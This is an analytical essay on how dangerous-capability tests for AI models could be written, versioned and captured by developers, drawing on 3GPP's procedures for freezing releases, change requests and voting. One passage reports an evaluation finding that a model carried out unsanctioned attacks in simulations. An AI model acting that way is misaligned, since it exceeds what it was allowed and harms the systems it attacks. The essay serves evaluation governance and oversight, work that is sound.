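# How to version dangerous-capability tests for AI without letting leading developers control them

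## What a dangerous-capability standard contains and how it can be captured

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers need such tests because they train their models rather than design them piece by piece, so they have no plan that specifies what a model can do. They find out by trying the model, and *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) notes that even this sometimes fails to reveal what it can do.

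The tests take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that produces a score. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Red-teamers try to get around a model's safeguards. In-house teams and outside evaluators share the work, often under intense time pressure, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, first evaluated leading models in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and published findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

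Barnett and Thiergart break the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the developer withholds the model, or stops training it, until someone has dealt with the risk. A low score serves as a ground for releasing the model. Companies rely on such results in their own safety policies, in voluntary commitments to the White House and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

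A low score justifies releasing a model only if the evaluators have considered every relevant threat and failure on the proxy means the model would also fail at the harmful act. The evaluators must also have brought out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so at present for models that act on their own.

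### What a standard adds to a benchmark

Two laboratories can run the same benchmark and reach opposite conclusions because one lets the model retry and the other does not. An evaluation standard is a shared set of written rules for the whole test. It specifies the hazard (for instance, help with growing a dangerous virus), the tasks, and how testers score answers. It also specifies the elicitation, meaning which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, how much computing it may use, and whether testers switch off its safeguards. It sets a threshold, the result at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need more safeguards or a halt, and lists what testers must report so that an outsider can check the rest.

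Existing documents cover some of these parts. STREAM is a checklist of what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues state that it covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, describes good practice for running automated evaluations but does not cover how to build them or interpret the results. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. NIST acknowledged in its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

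### How the rules of a test decide the verdict

A hypothetical standard has 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60. With one attempt at each task, a model solves 40, so the developer may release it. If the same model gets ten attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved when any attempt works, it solves 65. The developer must then add safeguards or stop, even though the tasks and the threshold haven't changed.

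The jump follows from the formula for scoring repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from those runs succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses this formula and also limits how many rounds of interaction the model gets. A task that the model solves once in ten runs adds 0.1 to its one-attempt score and 1 to its ten-attempt score. As testers allow more attempts, the score depends less on how reliable the model is and more on whether it can do the task at all.

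The number of attempts a standard allows should depend on the attacker. Someone probing a server can try ten times and will know when an attempt works, while someone growing a virus may lose weeks on each failure and never learn which step went wrong. If a standard sets a threshold of 60 but doesn't set the number of attempts, whoever runs the test can determine the result by choosing how many to allow.

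Effects of this size occur in real tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by 6.4 points on research-level mathematics, by 17.3 on a set of expert questions, and by amounts in between on the other three benchmarks. Larger computing budgets can also improve performance, but the effect varies by test. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), the leading models had an 80% chance of finishing hacking tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. But McFadyen and colleagues found that a far larger budget added almost nothing on a medical benchmark.

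Even the setting for how long a model reasons can change its result. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a test of finding software vulnerabilities, one model given feedback on its attempts passed 25.0% of trials at low effort and 38.3% at high effort. There were only 60 trials at each setting, so the difference was eight successes. Without feedback, the model did slightly worse at medium effort than at low effort.

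The way a test is scored can hide progress altogether. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and the newer o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single right answer. When the test's makers required every right answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A regulator who saw only the single-answer scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

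### Where a developer could steer the test

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Applied to tests, capture occurs when firms steer a rule or test that applies to them so that it serves them rather than its public purpose. It is not capture when a company persuades a regulator to adopt a better test. The paper stresses that some industry input is desirable because regulators need the expertise.

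The classic worry about capture is that big firms welcome heavy rules because small rivals cannot afford them. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would instead lead to weak regulation or none. A dangerous-capability standard could be captured in either way. A leading AI developer might want a test that its models pass easily, or one so expensive that only a firm of its size can run it.

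The most basic way to capture a standard is to influence which hazards it covers, because models are not tested for the hazards it omits. Agenda-setting came up more than any other form of influence in Wei and colleagues' study, in 15 of 17 interviews. It included drawing officials' attention toward some uses of AI and away from others, and choosing safety metrics.

Whoever writes the tasks decides what counts as a fair stand-in for harm. If the tasks are harder than the harmful act itself, a model can fail them and still be dangerous. Outsiders often cannot check whether the tasks are a good match. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the questions tested recall or planning. There are legitimate reasons to keep questions private, since published ones can leak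 into training data and some would help an attacker, but secrecy also shields badly built tests from scrutiny.

Elicitation is probably the easiest part to weaken quietly, because testing with little effort produces the same low score as a weak model. Reed and colleagues looked at three developers' reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed, and found that none fully described its elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives half marks on this point to a framework that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but offers no evidence that these match what real attackers would try.

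Changing the threshold is another way to capture a standard. In the invented example, raising it from 60 to 66 clears the model without changing any task. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. But thresholds sometimes have to change for good reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computing used in a model's first phase of training as an early measure that went wrong, and recommends that any threshold written into rules be open to change. A proposal to move a threshold is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself.

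Developers can also capture a standard by delaying its revision, without changing any of its text. UK AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger computing budget, so a test with its budget kept at last year's level understates the newest models' capabilities most. A firm about to launch a model benefits if the revision is delayed until after the launch. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies, though nobody else in the study mentioned this.

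Developers also hold the models, so they have a large say in who may test them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap, from putting questions to the model with minimal background information to inspecting its internals with comprehensive documentation.

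### Steering and dependence

None of these channels requires bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture "need not be a corrupt" process. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone how to get the most out of their model, so a regulator who wants good elicitation will naturally ask them. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more, and warns against letting those firms become the only judges of what regulators need to know. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) likewise says that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant companies, which have their own interests in the matter.

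Outsiders may be unable to tell steering from dependence. One developer might propose a single attempt per task because ten would cost too much, and another because it has noticed that its model would cross the threshold if given ten. Disclosure rules and a public record of who proposed what can expose deliberate steering, but they do little about dependence, which ends only when people outside the companies can write the tasks and run the models themselves. Wei and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds, including more transparency and more technical expertise in government and civil society.

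The extent of capture so far is disputed. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many disliked how much influence industry had. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more alarmed, calling AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

### When an evaluation passes for a standard

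Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, think the problem starts with how people talk about tests. A standard is ordinarily a technical rule that experts have agreed on, usually within a recognized body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In other industries, people agree on a standard and then evaluate products against it, but Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluations come first and then stand in for a standard nobody agreed on. When a company describes its tests in the language of standards, they seem as legitimate as if experts had deliberated over them, and the fact that the company wrote them is taken as proof that it was qualified to do so. Authority then shifts from regulation to evaluations, and from specialists in fields such as consumer protection and civil rights to AI experts.

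The argument fits best where a developer writes, runs and interprets its own test. Abdu and Jacobs say that companies can choose evaluations strategically because there is little consensus on which ones suit which purposes. NIST's remark about emerging practices supports this, and so does the way developers reported the virology test. All three developers in Reed and colleagues' comparison used a version of that test, but Google left out the human experts' scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence intervals.

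The essay is weaker as an account of effects. Abdu and Jacobs rely mostly on texts, including OpenAI's safety page and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These texts show how companies talk, but not whether that talk changed any official's decision. Many of their examples also concern matters like fairness and bias, where a single number hides a political question. Whether a model can help someone grow a virus is closer to a question of fact, though how much help is too much remains a matter of judgment. Companies also aren't the only ones testing models. UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, a result that a captured tester would be unlikely to publicize.

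Abdu and Jacobs do not believe that turning evaluations into formal standards would solve the problem, and they note that critics have long complained about industry's influence in standards bodies too. They want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and procedures that represent the public interest when either is written. That seems right, and it means that whether a test is called an evaluation or a standard matters less than who decides the hazards, tasks and thresholds, and how often those decisions are reviewed.

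### Stale tests and constant revision

A test that never changes eventually becomes saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or rules out dangerous capabilities. UK AISI has estimated that, at a fixed computing budget, the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. ISO standards typically come up for revision every five years (Fort 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*), although a committee can start sooner.

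When a test is revised often, scores from different versions stop being comparable, and every new version reopens the choices that a developer might want to steer. Each revision also requires drafting, trial runs and meetings. A leading developer can staff all of this work, while a university group or a consumer organization may manage only a little of it. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. The imbalance in paid staff is unlikely to be much smaller in standards work.

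Abdu and Jacobs recount that around the 1980s, small consortia of private firms began to write standards faster than the traditional bodies by skipping the wider deliberation and serving a narrower set of interests. Fort sees a similar trade-off among governments. She rates a group of like-minded states high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a worldwide body high on legitimacy but low on the other two. These ratings are her judgments, not measurements, but they match the consortia's history. Mobile phone technology also moves quickly, but its standards body, 3GPP, gathers changes into numbered releases and then freezes each one, which at least limits when the choices are open.

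## How 3GPP issues, freezes and retires its specifications

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project, or 3GPP, writes the technical specifications for mobile phone networks, from 3G to today's 5G and the planned 6G. Regional standards bodies founded it in 1998 to develop a common system for Europe, Asia and North America, according to Baron, Gupta and Roberts in *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (2015). It now has seven member bodies, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. Hundreds of companies and other organizations take part by joining one of the seven. More than 590 delegates came to the June 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026).

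*6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how sixteen working groups draft the specifications and send them to three plenary groups, which meet every three months. One handles the radio link between phones and base stations, another handles services and overall architecture, and the third handles the core network and phones. 3GPP is not a legal entity, and its specifications have no legal standing until the partner bodies republish them as their own standards. Under 3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025), the partners should not change the technical content when they republish it.

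A phone from one manufacturer has to work with a base station from another, so both companies need to follow the same specifications. Neither wants to wait until those are finished to start designing. *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the ETSI edition of 3GPP's rules for handling specifications (TR 21.900), notes that industry implements specifications "almost in parallel with the writing of them" and therefore needs strict and fast procedures for changes. A careless change could make a finished chip design useless, or leave two companies building to different versions of the same text.

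### From draft to change control

Every specification has a version number of the form x.y.z. The first number indicates the specification's stage of development until 3GPP approves it, and its release after that. The second number goes up by one when a new version contains technical changes, and the third when the changes are purely editorial. Whenever one number goes up, the numbers to its right reset to zero.

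A specification starts as version 0.0.0. The working group appoints an editor, called a rapporteur, who usually comes from a member company. At this stage the group can change the draft without formalities. When the group judges that the text is at least 60% stable, the secretariat renumbers it 1.0.0 and sends it to the plenary group for information. At about 80%, it becomes 2.0.0 and goes to the plenary group for approval. ETSI's edition calls these percentages "obviously subjective" and leaves the decision to the working group.

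When a specification is approved, the first part of its version number becomes the release number. A specification that first appears in Release 4 goes straight from 2.0.0 to 4.0.0. From then on it is under change control, so nobody may alter its technical content except through a change request, a formal proposal on a standard form.

Any member may submit a change request. The form lists the proposer, the version to be changed, the reason for the change and the consequences of not making it. The proposer attaches the affected pages with the new wording marked, and has to check whether the change would contradict any other specification. If it would, the request must be accompanied by matching requests for those specifications. Once the working group agrees, the plenary group accepts, rejects or postpones the request as a whole, so each request should deal with a single topic.

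The secretariat gives every change request a number that it never reuses, even if the request is rejected, and records each revision and decision in a database on 3GPP's file server. An outsider can trace a changed sentence to the company that proposed it. 3GPP handles changes to TR 21.900 in the same way, and the document's *Change history* goes back to 1999 and includes a 2021 request to replace "Chairman" with "Chair".

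Each request must also have a category, or the plenary group automatically rejects it. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025) lists the five categories in use (A, B, C, D and F). The last column of the table below gives the rule for a frozen release.

| Category | Kind of change | In a frozen release |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repeats in a later release a change made to an earlier one | Allowed if the original change was allowed |
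| B | Adds or deletes a feature | Barred, with narrow exceptions |
| C | Changes how an existing feature works | Barred, with the same exceptions |
| D | Editorial | Barred |
| F | Corrects an error or ambiguity | Essential corrections only |

A change request's category matters most after a freeze, when a company that missed the deadline might present a new function as a correction. The definition of category F, which covers corrections, makes this difficult. The request must fix an instruction that makes the system work incorrectly, an ambiguity that could stop products from working together, a mistake in carrying out an earlier request, or a mismatch between specifications that involves no new function.

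### What a freeze allows

A release is a set of specifications from which someone could build a complete mobile system. When the plenary groups decide that all the planned features are in, they freeze the release, and new features go into the next one. 3GPP's current rules, in *"Freezing" of specifications*, then allow a correction only where "a frequently occurring case is not handled properly" because of an error or significant ambiguity. 3GPP calls this FASMO, for "frequent and serious misoperation". Very rare faults and spelling mistakes are left uncorrected. Members may also fix an approved change that was written into the text incorrectly.

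A change request can still add a function to a frozen specification (category B) or alter one (category C) if it removes a contradiction within that specification or brings it into line with another in the same release. For example, the protocol document may lack part of a feature that the architecture document describes. The meeting must agree by consensus that the exception is justified.

3GPP freezes a release in stages. Stage 1 describes the service as a user would see it, stage 2 sets out the architecture, and stage 3 specifies the protocols in detail. The machine-readable code that defines the messages between phones and networks freezes last. Vendors can then start building compatible commercial products, as analyst Prakash Sangam explains in *Confused about which version of 3GPP Rel. 15 will be used* (2018).

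The plenary groups set the freeze dates in advance and should keep to them even if some features are unfinished. A late feature moves to the next release. If it needs only a few more months, its working group can ask for an extension, generally of no more than two quarterly meetings. 3GPP may postpone the freeze itself if so many important features are late that the release would contain little new.

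A fixed freeze date makes it hard for one company to delay everyone else. It may also make it easier to keep out a rival's feature, since a few months of objections could make it miss the freeze.

### Correcting two releases at once

Companies keep using an old release after a new one has opened, so 3GPP often has to maintain several versions of the same specification. TR 21.900 gives an example from 3GPP's early years. A specification in Release 99, whose version numbers begin with 3, has reached version 3.5.0 when a member proposes a new feature. The plenary group approves the feature for Release 4, and the secretariat produces version 4.0.0. Version 3.5.0 stays in use without the feature.

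Later, someone finds an error in text that both versions share. A category F request corrects the older version, which becomes 3.6.0. A second request, of category A, makes the equivalent correction to the newer version, which becomes 4.1.0. 3GPP calls this a mirror change request. Release 4 is still open, so members make two functional changes to it. Then someone finds a second error in the shared text.

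| Event | Release 99 version | Release 4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new feature | 3.5.0 | none |
| New feature (B) | 3.5.0 | 4.0.0 |
| First shared correction (F, mirrored as A) | 3.6.0 | 4.1.0 |
| Two functional changes (C) | 3.6.0 | 4.3.0 |
| Second shared correction (F, mirrored as A) | 3.7.0 | 4.4.0 |

Versions 3.7.0 and 4.4.0 contain the same two corrections, but their numbers don't show this. To find out which errors a version still contains, an engineer has to read its change history.

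The plenary group must approve, reject or postpone a correction and its mirrors together, which keeps the releases from differing by accident. A correction and its mirror may be worded differently, since earlier changes may have altered the surrounding text, but they must have the same effect. Members can also leave an error in older releases on purpose. ETSI's edition gives the example of an error that dates from Release 13 but isn't serious enough to correct that far back. Members correct it in Release 15 and mirror the correction in later releases, so Releases 13 and 14 keep the error.

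### Closing, withdrawing and lapsing

A closed specification stays available, so companies with equipment built to it can still consult it, but 3GPP no longer changes it, even to fix an error that it has fixed in a later release. The current text, 3GPP's *"Closing" of specifications*, allows the plenary groups to close a specification in one release only if they have closed it in all earlier ones, so the oldest versions close first.

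A withdrawn version no longer belongs to the valid set. 3GPP withdraws an obsolete specification if leaving it available would confuse engineers, for instance because it contradicts a later one.

3GPP's *Diligent assessment* sets out a procedure that makes it difficult to withdraw a specification quietly. Members have to name the withdrawal as an objective of a work item, the formal description of a piece of work that a plenary group approves. They may not put it under the catch-all item for small improvements. 3GPP also posts a public notice on its website listing the specifications and versions affected, the date of the decision and the plenary group that will receive comments from outsiders. Outsiders can object, but the plenary group makes the decision.

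Before withdrawing a specification, the plenary group must also check that no other 3GPP specification refers to it and raise change requests to remove any references. After that, nobody may produce new versions in the same release or carry the specification into the next one. It may remain in earlier releases and even be developed there, but anyone who proposes a new function must state on the form that the specification has been withdrawn from a later release. According to the procedure's change history, 3GPP adopted it only in December 2016, 18 years after 3GPP was founded.

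A specification can also drop out of the current set without being withdrawn, because nothing passes into a new release automatically. Before a release is complete, each group reviews the specifications it is responsible for and decides which to carry forward. Even if a specification is still useful and needs no changes, the plenary group has to decide to reissue it under the new release number. The work therefore falls on the people who want to keep a specification.

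3GPP applies a similar check to unfinished work. A new work item needs the support of at least four members, who should then contribute to it. Under 3GPP's working procedures, if an item makes no progress for a given period, typically six months, the plenary group automatically considers stopping it, but must justify any proposal to do so. 3GPP flags the item as stopped until the end of the following month, and its coordinating group then ends the work unless a member raises a substantial objection.

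### How often releases appear

TR 21.900 calls for roughly one release a year, but 3GPP has usually been slower. It named its first release after the year 1999 and froze Release 14 in March 2017. That makes 11 further releases in a little over 17 years, or about one every 19 months.

The table below gives the more recent dates. Those up to Release 20 come from 3GPP's *Releases*, and those for Release 21 come from Ngo and colleagues. The functional freeze stops new features, and the end date marks roughly when the detailed protocols become stable.

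| Release | Functional freeze | End date | Months since previous end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | March 2019 | June 2019 | – |
| 16 | July 2020 | July 2020 | 13 |
| 17 | March 2022 | June 2022 | 23 |
| 18 | March 2024 | June 2024 | 24 |
| 19 | September 2025 | December 2025 | 18 |
| 20 (planned) | March 2027 | June 2027 | 18 |
| 21 (planned) | December 2028 | March 2029 | 21 |

Release 17 was late because of the pandemic. 3GPP had expected to finish it in 2021, but in December 2020 the plenary groups set new dates of March and June 2022, as Tomás reports in *What is the timeline for 3GPP Release 17?*. The groups met both new dates. 3GPP uses partial deadlines to catch delays early. For the 5G part of Release 20, the slides in ATIS's *3GPP Release 20* (2026) show that at least 80% of the architecture work is due in June 2026 and the rest in September.

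These intervals are long by the standards of AI. At the pace UK AISI has estimated, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. 3GPP also expects a considerable number of refinements and corrections for at least two years after a release's end date. Releases are 18 to 24 months apart, so members are usually still correcting one when the next comes out.

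### The early delivery of 5G

3GPP delivered Release 15, which contained the first 5G specifications, in three parts so that it could finish the most urgent part first. The table shows only the last part. Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, writes in *The first 5G standard is complete* (2018) that it led a coalition of companies that committed to a faster schedule in early 2017. *Another set of 5G standards was just released* (Dano, 2019) reports that operators around the world were also asking for 5G sooner than 3GPP's engineers had expected.

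3GPP approved the early part in December 2017, a year ahead of the original schedule. It covered 5G radio equipment that relies on an existing 4G network to control it, which was enough for operators such as AT&T and Verizon to start work with their suppliers. The main part followed in June 2018 and let a 5G network run on its own. The late part, in March 2019, added other ways to combine 4G and 5G equipment for operators moving from 4G to 5G. The code for each part froze about three months after approval.

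The plan achieved its main aim. Commercial 5G networks were beginning to appear by April 2019 (Dano). But the code freeze of March 2018 had not produced a text that companies could safely build to. Corrections came out every quarter, and people in the industry worried that companies would build to different versions. Sangam reported in December 2018 that the major firms had settled on the September version, which came six months after the first code freeze. Even that version needed additions. Balazs Bertenyi, then chair of the radio group, wrote in *RAN adjusts schedule for 2nd wave of 5G specifications* (2018) that the first networks would also use selected change requests from that December's meeting.

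Haste did not cause all of this. Sangam, who had worked at Qualcomm and Ericsson, points out that 3GPP also corrected its 2G, 3G and 4G specifications every quarter, and that hardly anyone outside the field noticed. An analyst told Dano in 2019 that companies had submitted still more fixes to Release 15. But neither Dano nor Bertenyi counts the corrections, so we can't tell from their accounts whether a hurried release needed more than a slow one.

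The effect on the rest of the schedule is clearer. 3GPP had gained a year on the first part of Release 15, but Bertenyi explains that the radio group had concentrated so heavily on making the first two parts stable that the late part slipped by three months. The group also delayed Release 16 by three months and used the time to put a gap between finishing the physical layer, which defines the radio signal, and finishing the protocols and performance requirements that build on it. Bertenyi says the gap was meant to make future releases more stable, which suggests that the group thought it had been writing the layers too close together.

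Few operators still wanted the late part by the time it arrived. Lorenzo Casaccia, who led Qualcomm's work on technical specifications, told Dano that "the jury is out on whether anyone will use them ever". He thought the three-way split made technical sense but looked bad to the public, and he would not call it a great idea. His doubts carry some weight because Qualcomm had pushed for the faster schedule.

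For 6G, 3GPP plans to deliver Release 21 in one piece, with a code freeze in March 2029. IEEE ComSoc reports a checkpoint a year earlier, when 80% of the work should be done. However, migration, the subject of Release 15's late part, has come up again because operators need to know how they will move from 5G to 6G. The radio group's chair, Younsun Kim of Samsung, said in June 2026 that "no decisions were possible" on the migration options and that he hoped for proposals in September. Vodafone warned that members could make a good choice in September only if they stopped putting off the decisions that affect hardware.

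## How far large firms dominate 3GPP

3GPP makes most of its decisions by consensus, which allowed its members to put off choosing a route from 5G to 6G. The current rules (3GPP, 2026), which took effect on January 13, define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned.

Some 3GPP members carry more weight than others. Any organization that joins through one of the seven partner bodies can earn a vote, and a company can register each of its subsidiaries as a separate member. 3GPP had 848 memberships in September 2023 but about 550 member companies, according to three Qualcomm employees writing for PYMNTS (2024). A large company can also send more engineers and write more proposals than a small one. In recent years, 3GPP has tightened its rules on votes and chairs, but it has done much less about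 differences in staff and expertise.

### Consensus first, then 71%

If members cannot agree, the chair can call a vote. A proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count. When members vote at a meeting, at least 30% of those entitled to vote must take part. The chair must phrase the question so that a yes vote means taking an action. If members must choose between two options, the chair decides which one they vote on first, and they vote on the second only if the first fails.

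If 3GPP required strict consensus, a few stubborn members could hold up a group for months. 3GPP therefore lets a chair declare a "working agreement" when a substantial majority prefers one approach and a small minority keeps objecting. Work continues on the majority's approach, and opponents have until seven days before the next eligible meeting to challenge it. A challenge leads to a formal vote. If the approach gets less than 71%, the group has to undo every change it made under the agreement.

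3GPP rarely holds formal votes. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* listed 13 technical votes between 2019 and April 2024, two of them cancelled. The number is low partly because 3GPP paused formal votes in March 2022 for each group's next two meetings, so that companies could first earn voting rights they couldn't earn during the pandemic. But one radio working group received 2,586 documents at a meeting that May, so members clearly settle nearly everything without a vote.

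Members still negotiate with a possible vote in mind. In 3GPP's *Voting Rights* (2021), a collection of members' comments on how to award votes, Samsung opposed giving every member a vote in every group. It thought companies would be less willing to compromise if they could force a vote.

### Earning a vote by turning up

A member gains a vote in a group at the second meeting it attends in person. If it attends only online, it needs three consecutive meetings. Any member loses its vote after missing three meetings in a row, or two in a row if at least one was online.

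Hayes, who chairs the group that maintains 3GPP's rules, explains in *Procedures for the New Age* that members gain voting rights by showing commitment to a group through attendance. This requirement also makes it hard for a company to swing a vote by filling the room with newcomers that day.

But attendance costs money, and several large companies wanted to make votes harder to earn. In the 2021 comments, Huawei suggested that a member should have to attend perhaps six online meetings in a row to gain a vote and should lose it after missing one. Another member, Novamint, objected to such proposals, saying that tying votes to attendance "will only favour more and more big companies" because only they could afford to attend all the meetings. It wanted every member to have a vote in any group it registered for. Deutsche Telekom also wanted all members to have votes.

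A large company can get more votes from one delegate's attendance than a small one can. A delegate may represent only one member at a meeting but can represent a different one at the next. Suppose one delegate rotates among three subsidiaries of the same company. Each subsidiary misses only two in-person meetings in a row, so none loses its place, and after six meetings all three have votes. The delegate can cast one in person and the other two by proxy, since each voting member may carry proxies for up to five others.

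Members knew about this by 2021, when Deutsche Telekom complained that voting rights "pile up" as delegates change the organization they represent. Xiaomi warned that one proposed alternative, tying votes to a mailing list, would let a contact person switch between a company's memberships to keep a vote for each.

### The caps on corporate groups

Until 2023, a company could use as many votes as its subsidiaries had earned. The last archived 3GPP rules from before the change gave each voting member one vote and set no limit for members with the same owner. They also noted that proxies could help a large company with several memberships coordinate its position.

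3GPP's Project Co-ordination Group, which oversees the technical groups, then capped each corporate group at 16 votes per ballot, with at most 8 through any one regional partner. The proposal was document 7 of the coordination group's 51st meeting, held on October 24–25, 2023, according to WhatTheSpec, a search site for 3GPP documents. 3GPP added the caps to its voting software on February 15, 2024, and the rules' change history lists them under February 21.

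Neither the change history nor the elections page gives a reason for the caps. The 2021 complaints suggest that 3GPP wanted to stop companies from accumulating votes through subsidiaries. This is an inference, because the complaints came two years before the caps, while members were debating how to count online attendance.

The caps depend on companies declaring their own subsidiaries. A member that declares no corporate group counts as a separate group, so an undeclared subsidiary would escape the caps. But members can see each other's declarations, and rivals have a good reason to check them.

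### How much 16 votes can block

A proposal needs at least 71% of the votes cast, so it fails if more than 29% are against it. A company casting 16 votes against can therefore block a proposal alone if members cast up to 55 votes in total. With 55 votes, the other 39 come to only 70.9%. With 56, the other 40 come to 71.4%, and the proposal passes if all of them support it.

| Votes against | Who might cast them | Largest ballot in which they can block |
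|---|---|---|
| 8 | One company, through one regional partner | 27 |
| 16 | One company, through two or more partners | 55 |
| 32 | Two companies at the cap | 110 |
| 48 | Three companies at the cap | 165 |

A large company's voting power therefore depends heavily on turnout. In a working group with 100 eligible members, 30 votes are enough for a valid ballot, and one company could cast more than half of them. In a well-attended plenary meeting, the same company would need allies. The rules allow such alliances, and each ally counts as a separate corporate group with its own cap.

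The same 16 votes are much less useful for getting something adopted. If everyone else votes against, they reach 71% only when the total is 22 votes or fewer. The high threshold and the cap together therefore protect members better against a company trying to push its own technology through than against one trying to stop a change. This could be a serious weakness in a standard for dangerous-capability tests, where a developer that benefits from an outdated test needs only to block its revision.

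A proposed work item needs only four supporters, a rule that should prevent one company from filling the program with its own projects. But 3GPP treats affiliated companies as a group only when determining rights in formal votes. On a literal reading, four subsidiaries of the same company could be the four supporters. The plenary group would still have to approve the item, and its members would see the supporters' names.

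### Chairs and appeals

Chairs have influence at points where members do not normally vote. According to Baron and colleagues, a working group's chair decides which documents the group discusses at a meeting. Chairs can also declare working agreements, and they appoint the editors who turn the results of a discussion into text.

Members elect chairs and vice-chairs to two-year terms by secret ballot. A chair may serve a second consecutive term, but can stand again after that only if nobody else has stood by a deadline about two to three weeks before the meeting. A candidate who wins 71% of the vote in the first round is elected. If nobody does, further rounds follow, and in a contest between two candidates the one with more votes wins. The caps on corporate groups also apply to these ballots, and 3GPP holds far more elections than technical votes.

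Other rules spread the posts among companies and regions. The chair and vice-chairs of a plenary group should not share a corporate group, a world region or a regional partner. In a working group, which has up to three leaders, no more than two may be linked to the same partner through their companies' headquarters. After four years with two leaders linked to the same partner, the group must go four years with no more than one. 3GPP lists these working-group rules under February 2025. None of these limits apply when no other candidate is available, which gives an advantage to companies that can spare a senior engineer for two years.

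The rules came after a shift in who held the posts. Chinese organizations' share of chairs and vice-chairs rose from 17% in 2012 to 19% in 2017 and 36% in 2021, according to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standardization. Among companies, Samsung held seven posts in October 2021, Huawei held six, and China Mobile, Ericsson and Qualcomm held four each. US officials have testified that Huawei's growing number of leadership posts in standards bodies may lead to standards that disadvantage others.

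Counting the posts each company holds does not show that chairs favored their employers. The think tank ITIF concluded in *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape and How It Impacts U.S. Strategy* (2021) that the bodies writing 5G standards appeared to be working well, although it thought US policymakers were right to be wary of Chinese attempts to manipulate them. These posts have since changed hands or come up for renewal. In 2025, 3GPP decided who would hold 17 of its 18 chair posts and 30 of its 38 vice-chair posts.

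A member that thinks a chair has been biased can have its objection recorded in the minutes and take it to the coordination group. It can also appeal to the group against a chair's ruling on a vote, but the ruling stands in the meantime. The coordination group also tries to reach consensus before voting. If it does vote, each of the seven regional partners has one vote, so the 71% threshold requires five votes. No company votes in its own name. The group can also refuse to appoint the elected chair of a plenary group because of a "severe company or geographical imbalance", but only by consensus.

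Members can remove an ineffective chair. Thirty percent of a group's members can demand a secret ballot on dismissal, which needs the usual 71% of the vote. A company with many allies could therefore protect a poor chair just as it could block a proposal.

### Who writes the proposals

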